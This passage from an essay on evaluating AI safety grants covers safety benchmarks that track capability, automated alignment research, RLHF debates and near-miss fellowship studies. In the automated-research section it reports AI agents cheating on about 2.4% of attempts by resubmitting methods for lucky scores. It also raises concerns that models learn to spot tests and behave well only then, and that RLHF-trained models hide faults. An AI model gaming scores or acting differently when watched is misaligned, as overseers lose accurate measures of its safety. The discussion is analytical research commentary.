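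| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were closely correlated with models' general capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

Even when the correlation is high, a model that repeats fewer misconceptions has improved in that respect, but it would probably have improved without a safety grant. Suppose scores rise by 10 points a year as models become more capable, and a grantee's method adds another 2. Comparing this year's models with last year's would credit the grant with all 12 points. Applying the method to one of two identical copies of a model and comparing their scores would show the 2 points that the method added.

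The choice of metric matters too. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, one had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other 20.1%. The first can still be useful for comparing methods on a single model.

These are 2024 results, and some later benchmarks are less correlated with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models choose harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. But a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety well. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed test a single exchange with the model, although people increasingly use AI for long tasks. Statistical practice is also often poor. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review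 of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found more basic problems in tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. One benchmark asks models to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" would score 0.69, better than five of the 21 models tested. Another benchmark gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much they complete. Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of 18 models on that test, but it was also one of the least knowledgeable and the worst at recognising harmless records as harmless. The score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a model can look safe because it can't do the task.

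The same study shows the risk of drawing conclusions from a handful of models. Among seven models, those that did better on one of these tests seemed to do worse on the other (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was close to zero (+0.02) when 18 models were included.

### Automated researchers and measured misbehaviour

The most direct proxy for safer systems is how often they misbehave. Researchers can measure this for failures they already know about, and recent work suggests that AI agents can reduce many of these failures with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

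Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the results. The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, achieves a quarter of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

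For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly reduced misbehaviour in longer simulated conversations. The methods did not eliminate the failures. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

The researchers also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea improved safety without failing the check on the model's other abilities.

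Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct contest. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates quality. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. The comparison shows that many attempts with feedback can beat one careful attempt without it, but not that the agents have better research judgement.

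Even so, a grant to reduce a failure that already has good benchmarks may add little, because a developer could soon get a similar result for very little money. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips, while one person's eight hours cost up to $1,200. Grants may do more good if they pay for finding new failures and building reliable tests for them.

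An early trial on a stronger model also went fairly well. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on a safety audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%.

The study doesn't show whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, or whether the methods harmed abilities that nobody measured. The agents also had no score to optimise for dangers that lack a benchmark. About 2.4% of their attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. The researchers' monitoring caught these attempts, but it might miss cheating by agents that try harder to hide it.

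Some safety research, such as judging whether a safety argument is sound, has no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice, leaving developers falsely confident. AI models judged safety proposals poorly in TASTE, which makes that worry more plausible. Measured misbehaviour could also fail as a surrogate, as CD4 counts did. If training teaches a model to recognise tests and behave well during them, the measured rate will fall while the danger stays the same.

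### Disagreement about the sign

In AI safety, people can agree that a project met its goals and still disagree about whether it did good or harm. By contrast, evaluators of a malaria programme all agree that fewer deaths are better, even if they disagree about how many lives it saved.

The best-known dispute is over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which became central to making chatbots such as ChatGPT. It was very successful as measured by papers, citations and adoption.

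Defenders of reinforcement learning from human feedback say it made models much better at following people's intentions and refusing harmful requests. They also say it gave researchers practical experience of steering AI systems, which they would need for more powerful ones. Critics reply that it mainly turned models that were hard to control into products, which attracted investment and sped up the race to build stronger systems. They also worry that a model trained to please people may learn to hide its faults.

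Benchmark evidence cannot settle this. Ren and colleagues found that scores for giving the answers people prefer mostly track capability, which fits the critics' view that people just prefer smarter assistants. But this correlation across models doesn't show what RLHF caused. Sycophancy was worse in more capable chat models, as critics might expect, but the trend was almost the same in models without chat training.

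The two sides also disagree about what would have happened without RLHF research. If companies would have found another way to make chatbots useful within a few months, the research did little to speed up the race. But they might then also have found another way to make their models follow instructions, in which case the research deserves less credit for its benefits too.

People who agreed on all of this could still disagree about whether a method raises or lowers the risk overall, because they differ on how much extra preparation time would help. Suppose a method cuts the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe by 1 percentage point but brings that AI forward by a year. The method raises the risk by 1 point overall if another year of preparation would have cut it by 2 points, but lowers it by half a point if that year would have cut it by only half a point. Nobody has measured how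 much a year of preparation would reduce the risk, and estimates depend on how quickly people expect safety research to progress and whether they think developers would use the extra time well.

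## Which evaluation methods carry over to AI safety grants, and which do not?

No existing method can measure how much a grant changed the risk of an AI catastrophe. Several can measure something narrower, such as a fellowship's effect on people's careers, and some of these methods need only records that funders and fellowships already hold.

### Near-miss comparisons

AI safety fellowships turn away most of their applicants, usually after scoring them. The evaluation specialist who audited 17 talent programmes in 2026 found that none had published a comparison group, and proposed using those scores for a regression discontinuity study. Programmes would pool their records, and researchers would compare applicants just above each programme's cutoff with those just below it. The main outcome would be whether someone was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications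 as a secondary outcome. Researchers can mostly look these up on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the study would not depend on who answers a survey.

The design assumes that applicants close to the cutoff are nearly alike. The auditor points to a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating barely moved, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers had started with a below-average rating. Changes that large could easily reorder applicants with similar scores. Marginal Revolution's *Regression Discontinuity Works* (2018) also describes a comparison across 15 studies in other fields, in which discontinuity estimates agreed well with randomised trials at the same cutoff.

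Leaf, a small charity in a neighbouring field, has already tried a similar comparison. It runs courses that encourage talented teenagers to consider careers that help others. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* (Harris, 2024) describes how Leaf followed up its 2023 summer residential course after three months, comparing accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones. There was some evidence of positive changes, but less than Leaf had hoped for given the cost. Three months is too short to learn much about careers, but the comparison did influence Leaf's decision to stop prioritising residential courses.

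### How many people a study needs

Suppose half of near-miss applicants work in AI safety 18 months later, and a fellowship would raise that to 60%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for a randomised trial:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

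The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power. The middle bracket reflects how much the results vary by chance.

A discontinuity study needs more people than a trial because everyone with a fellowship also has a higher score, and researchers have to separate the two effects. How many more depends on how the scores are spread. The World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations* gives sample-size multipliers for studies in which half the applicants get the programme. Researchers can also drop scores far from the cutoff, which makes the estimate more trustworthy but leaves less data. In four education studies, *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* found that this approach needed 9 to 17 times as many people as a trial.

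| Design | Multiplier | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 1 | 385 |
| Discontinuity, scores follow a bell curve | 2.75 | About 1,060 |
| Discontinuity, scores evenly spread | 4 | 1,540 |
| Discontinuity, distant scores dropped | 9–17 | About 3,500–6,500 |

MATS made about 120 offers for its summer 2026 round and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. Comparing those 63 with the 63 lowest-ranked fellows would have about a 20% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. The true effect would have to be about 25 points for the chance to reach 80%. Smaller programmes would have a lower chance of detecting the same effect on their own. For example, Pivotal, another research fellowship, has had 129 alumni in seven cohorts.

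Tracking more of the rejected applicants would help, and looking someone up takes little work. IES's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), a report for the US education department, puts the multiplier at only about 2.2 when a quarter of applicants get the programme. MATS had about 600 applicants in its final stage, and tracking all of them over about four rounds of that size would be enough to detect a 10-point effect. But this assumes that the chance of an AI safety career rises linearly with the score, so that people ranked 500th help to predict what would have happened to people ranked 100th without the programme. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate could be badly off.

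MATS also has no single cutoff, because mentors in each research stream rank their own applicants. Researchers would have to compare the last people admitted to each stream with the first people left out. Scores from different programmes aren't comparable either. A hiring manager who read the proposal warned that even members of one panel can use the same label for different qualities. The safest approach is to compare applicants only within the same programme and round, and then average the results.

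One estimate suggests that about 2,000 people will finish fellowships in 2026. If so, the whole field could supply enough people for the less demanding regression discontinuity designs, but not for the most cautious one. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) found that only 22% of 64 political-science analyses using this design had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is roughly a rise from 50% to 60%. Organisers could calculate the power before collecting any outcomes. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) discusses methods for cases like this, where researchers have every applicant's score but can follow up only some applicants.

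### Rejected applicants who train elsewhere

People who miss out on one fellowship can often get into another. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* includes a grid of alternatives to send them. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes an applicant who got no offer from MATS and was initially rejected by SPAR, a mentorship programme. The applicant joined SPAR after two mentors got in touch to ask what had happened and the organisers found a place. A study of either programme that counted this applicant as untrained would be wrong.

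If 40% of near-miss applicants got equally good training elsewhere, a 10-point effect would appear as 6 points, and a study would need about 2.8 times as many people to detect it (1 ÷ 0.6²). The 6-point estimate would be right for a donor deciding whether to fund one more fellowship while the others continue, but it would understate what all the fellowships achieve together.

Measuring employment at 18 months could also miss a benefit of the fellowship. MATS says it mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster. If fellows found jobs after nine months and near-miss applicants after 15, both groups would have jobs at 18 months, and the study would find no effect even though the fellowship had saved six months. The auditor has suggested measuring the time to a first job, which avoids this problem.

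Several people who discussed the proposal worried about who would run the analysis, since a programme analysing its own records could publish only if the results were flattering. To guard against this, a programme could publish its analysis plan in advance and have applicants' careers judged by someone who doesn't know who was accepted. Applicants provided their data for selection, so programmes would also need their consent or another legal basis to use it in research.

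For grants to research projects, near-miss comparisons face the same problem of small numbers. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals. Even if panels had ranked them all on one scale, a simple comparison with the other 41 could reliably detect a difference in success rates only if it were about 28 percentage points or more. Many AI safety grants have no near misses, for example when grantmakers think of an organisation the field lacks and recruit someone to start it.

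### Other quasi-experiments

Instrumental variables would need even more data. If a funder randomly assigned applications to generous and strict reviewers whose approval rates differed by 20 percentage points, a 10-point effect of funding would appear as a 2-point difference between the two groups. Detecting that would take nearly 10,000 applications in each group. Staff shortages might be another instrument. A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving says nobody had time to assess some proposals that plausibly deserved funding, so the organisation turned them down or delayed them. But busy periods affect a few dozen proposals, and the field may also be changing quickly at those times.

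Difference-in-differences works poorly for people entering the field. Most have never worked in AI safety before they apply, so their starting output is zero and the method reduces to comparing funded and unfunded applicants afterwards. It is more useful for established research groups with several years of output, but funders probably choose groups that are already improving, and few similar groups lack funding.

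AI safety researchers can test a method on one of two identical copies of a model, which gives them a better comparison group than any foreign aid trial in villages. But this test doesn't measure the effect of the grant that paid for the method, because the method might have been developed without it.

### The dispute over randomising fellowships

Some readers of the audit wanted a stronger test. One suggested that, for a single round, MATS choose fellows at random from its best applicants, tell everyone the rules in advance, and follow both the applicants it chose and those it didn't for several years.

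One of MATS's leaders objected that choosing even slightly weaker fellows for the best mentors could do serious harm. The leader expects artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, within a few years. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them work with anyone else. Its most valuable results, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear after a fellowship, which is a long wait if artificial general intelligence is only a few years away.

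The auditor replied that this urgency is a reason to do the retrospective near-miss study, which would not change who gets a place or ask anything of mentors. Spending 15 minutes on each of 3,000 past applicants would take 750 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost less than $40,000, plus the cost of preparing records and handling consent. The auditor compared this with the $50 million that Kairos, the organisation behind SPAR, had just raised based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering around 80 people.

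How much randomising lowers the quality of a cohort depends on how many places are filled by lottery. Suppose that selectors rank MATS's 600 finalists, that the rankings explain 25% of the variation in how well people later perform, and that both follow bell curves. Choosing all 120 fellows by lottery from the top 240 would then lower the cohort's average quality by about 0.22 standard deviations compared with admitting the top 120, which is a substantial loss for mentors with little time. If MATS instead admitted the top 80 outright and filled the remaining 40 places by lottery from the next 80, the loss would be only about 0.02 standard deviations.

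Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) shows that, in a simple model, randomising more of the places always makes the estimate more precise but lowers the immediate value of the programme. The narrow draw would therefore take a long time to produce a precise estimate. With 40 winners and 40 losers in each round, MATS alone would need about ten rounds to reach 385 people per group. If fellowships with 2,000 places between them drew lots for a third of those places in the same way, they would have about 670 people in each group after one year.

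The leader's objection about quality is persuasive against the wide draw but much less so against the narrow one. The objection about mentors applies to both, although a mentor who is equally happy with two candidates for the last place might let chance decide. Either draw would still involve waiting for results.

People also disagreed about fairness. A fellowship can matter a great deal early in a career, and it seems harsh for the best applicant in a round to lose a place by chance. Supporters of the draw replied that luck already decides many places when rankings are noisy, and that publishing the rules of a draw at least makes the role of luck public. One suggested giving the losers a certificate saying they had qualified for the draw. The narrow draw avoids the harshest case because the strongest applicants get in without it.

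The leader also doubted that the answer would change much, beyond helping people compare fellowships with other uses of money and helping staff choose what to work on. The person who proposed the trial thought it would mainly help MATS improve. It might show, for example, that fellows get more jobs but no better ones, or that fewer of them end up making AI more capable instead of safer. The trial's value therefore depends on whether MATS or its funders would act on a disappointing result, and it would help if they said so beforehand.

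### When a few grants produce most of the value

Many funders expect heavy-tailed returns, where a few projects account for most of the total value. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued for "hits-based giving". A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Karnofsky argued that the best philanthropy may fail most of the time, and cited successes such as the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crops and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. A funder seeking hits should not insist on strong evidence beforehand, because projects with strong evidence usually have other funders already.

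This is an argument about how to choose grants, and it doesn't mean that funders need not check the results. But heavy tails do make checking much harder. Suppose 1 grant in 100 is worth 1,000 units and each of the rest is worth 1. The true average is

0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 ≈ 11

A funder that makes 100 such grants will often see a very different average:

| Large successes among 100 grants | Chance | Average value per grant |
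|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 1 |
| One | 37% | 11 |
| Two | 18% | 21 |
| Three or more | 8% | 31 or more |

More than a third of these portfolios would look 11 times worse than they should, through bad luck alone. Comparing funders is just as hard. A funder that picks large successes twice as often as another (2% of grants instead of 1%) will still fail to come out ahead about 39% of the time when each makes 100 grants. Telling them apart with 80% power would take about 2,300 grants each. Real cases are probably harder, because nobody knows in advance how large the successes can be. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) warns that with some heavy-tailed distributions, 92% of observations fall below the true average, and a sample average is informative only with far more data than researchers usually have.

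Near-miss comparisons have the same problem. With 20 projects on each side of a cutoff, there is a 67% chance that neither side contains a large success, and the study then misses most of what matters. If one side contains a large success, that side looks about 50 units better per project, and it could be the rejected side. The Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* notes that reviewers put future Nobel laureate Ardem Patapoutian's first application to study PIEZO2, now known to be a touch sensor, in the bottom half and rejected it.

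A single success is also weak evidence that a funder chooses well. A funder whose grants have a 1% chance of large success has a 63% chance of at least one such success in 100 grants. With a 0.5% success rate, the chance is still 39%. Seeing a success should therefore raise the odds that a funder is the better of these two by a factor of only about 1.6. This weakens arguments like the one Manifund makes from its early grant to Timaeus.

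The value of a success also depends on what would have happened without the grant. If each success worth 1,000 had a 90% chance of happening anyway, the grant would add only 100 on average, and the average effect per grant would fall from 11 to about 2. Funders whose returns come mostly from a few large successes should therefore investigate those successes most closely, for example by separately asking founders and other funders what they would have done. They should also publish how many grants they made, so readers can see how many attempts each success took. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed testing hits-based giving by counting the hits, and offered $1,500 to anyone who would do the study.

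As a quicker check, a grantmaker could forecast the chance that each project will reach some milestone within a year. If 100 projects each had a 30% chance, about 30 should succeed, and fewer than 21 or more than 39 successes would suggest that the forecasts were wrong. This can show whether grantmakers understand their projects, but not whether the projects needed the money.

### Are the best applicants the least affected?

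Heavy tails also led to a disagreement about near-miss studies of fellowships. Someone who has rated applicants for ML4Good's bootcamps said the programme exists mainly for its best three participants, who often have more impact than the other twelve combined. A near-miss study compares the 15th applicant with the 16th, so it would not measure the programme's effect on those three.

The auditor answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Their careers may be very valuable, but the programme might add little to them. The programme could make the biggest difference to applicants near the cutoff.

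Both could be right about the careers and still disagree about the programme, because a small improvement to a very valuable career can be worth more than a large improvement to a less valuable one. If a star's work is worth 1,000 units and a fellowship improves it by 2%, the gain is 20. If a marginal applicant's work is worth 10 and the fellowship improves it by half, the gain is 5. The marginal applicant would gain more only if the fellowship improved the star's work by less than 0.5%.

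Research grants seem to help some recipients more than others. European Research Council grants seemed to help the top-ranked winners more than those near the cutoff, while American grants helped younger economists and had no detectable effect on senior ones. To decide whether a fellowship should exist at all, a funder would therefore need evidence about the strongest fellows as well as a near-miss study. That evidence could come from years when some of the strongest applicants turned down their places, but the comparison would be biased because people who turn down a place usually have a good alternative.

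### Displacement and evidence from employers

A job placement adds a researcher to the field only if the person would not have entered the field anyway and the employer could not have filled the post as well with someone else. In the earlier example of a fellowship with 80 placements, only about six met both conditions.

A near-miss study can estimate only a fellowship's effect on the person who receives it, so it can show a benefit even when fellows have only taken jobs that other applicants would have got. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near-miss applicants compete for 100 jobs. Each group would get 50 jobs without the fellowship, but with it the fellows get 60 and the near-miss applicants get 40. A near-miss study would find a gap of 20 percentage points, as would a randomised trial, although the number of people working in AI safety had not changed.

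Employers are the best source of evidence on the second part of the test. The auditor suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if this person hadn't applied. Evaluators could also check how long vacancies stay open, how often employers re-advertise them, and why searches fail. If employers fill junior posts within weeks from a long list of good candidates, training more junior researchers probably adds little. A post that stays open for a year suggests a shortage.

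Very little of this evidence exists. The auditor found one organisation that came close to providing it, the careers charity 80,000 Hours. It reported 15 placements where the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired, but this doesn't show how good the next-best candidate was.

Managers' answers would have flaws too. People tend to think well of their own hires, so managers may underrate the runner-up. The runner-up may also take a job elsewhere and displace someone else, so the real loss or gain could occur several jobs away. Some alumni start organisations, which creates posts instead of filling them, but the money for those posts may come from a funder that would otherwise have supported another organisation.

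### Where the methods fail

All of these methods need a comparison, and there is none for the outcome donors care about most, the risk from advanced AI. Researchers could compare 19 countries that received American malaria money with 13 that did not. But everyone faces the same risk from AI, so even with more data on grants, researchers can't observe what that risk would have been if funders hadn't paid for safety research.

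Spillovers are almost as difficult. The Kenyan cash transfer trial could measure them because it covered 653 villages and randomly varied how many villages in each area received money. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) gives formulas for how many separate groups such a two-stage experiment needs. AI safety researchers read the same papers, use the same software and move between the same employers, so the field is closer to a single group than to many separate ones.

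Some of the most important work may also never become public. A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving says many of its most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe, and a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund says its notable advocacy grants are private. If a fellowship helps people get jobs at companies that publish little, while applicants who narrowly missed out go to universities and write papers, counting publications would make the fellowship look harmful even if the fellows' work was more useful.

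Finally, the technology may change before the results arrive. A fellowship that chose its fellows in January 2027 would have 18-month outcomes in July 2028 and a published study perhaps six months later. By then AI agents might do much of the work that junior researchers do now, as they already can for some well-defined failures. A retrospective study of earlier rounds would produce results sooner, but it would describe a job market that has already changed. Repeating a simple study every year would be more useful than making one very precise estimate of the past, because it would show whether the effect was rising or falling.

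### Methods compared

| Method | Question it can answer for AI safety grants | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled near-miss comparison | Does a fellowship change the careers of people near the cutoff? | Needs scores from many programmes and misses the strongest applicants |
| Lottery for the last places | The same question, with less risk of bias | Needs mentors' agreement and takes years |
| Generous and strict reviewers | Does funding change what applicants go on to do? | Needs thousands of applications |
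| Difference-in-differences | Do established groups produce more after a grant? | Funders may choose groups that are already improving |
| Identical copies of a model | Does a safety method reduce a known failure? | Measures the method's effect, not the grant's |
| Recorded forecasts | Do grantmakers understand what projects will deliver? | Tests predictions of results, not of what the money changed |
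| Investigation of large successes | Would this success have happened without the grant? | Relies on people's judgement and memory |
| Questions to employers | Could the employer have filled the post as well? | Managers may overrate the person they hired |
| Comparison of places with and without funding | None about the risk of catastrophe | Everyone shares the same risk |
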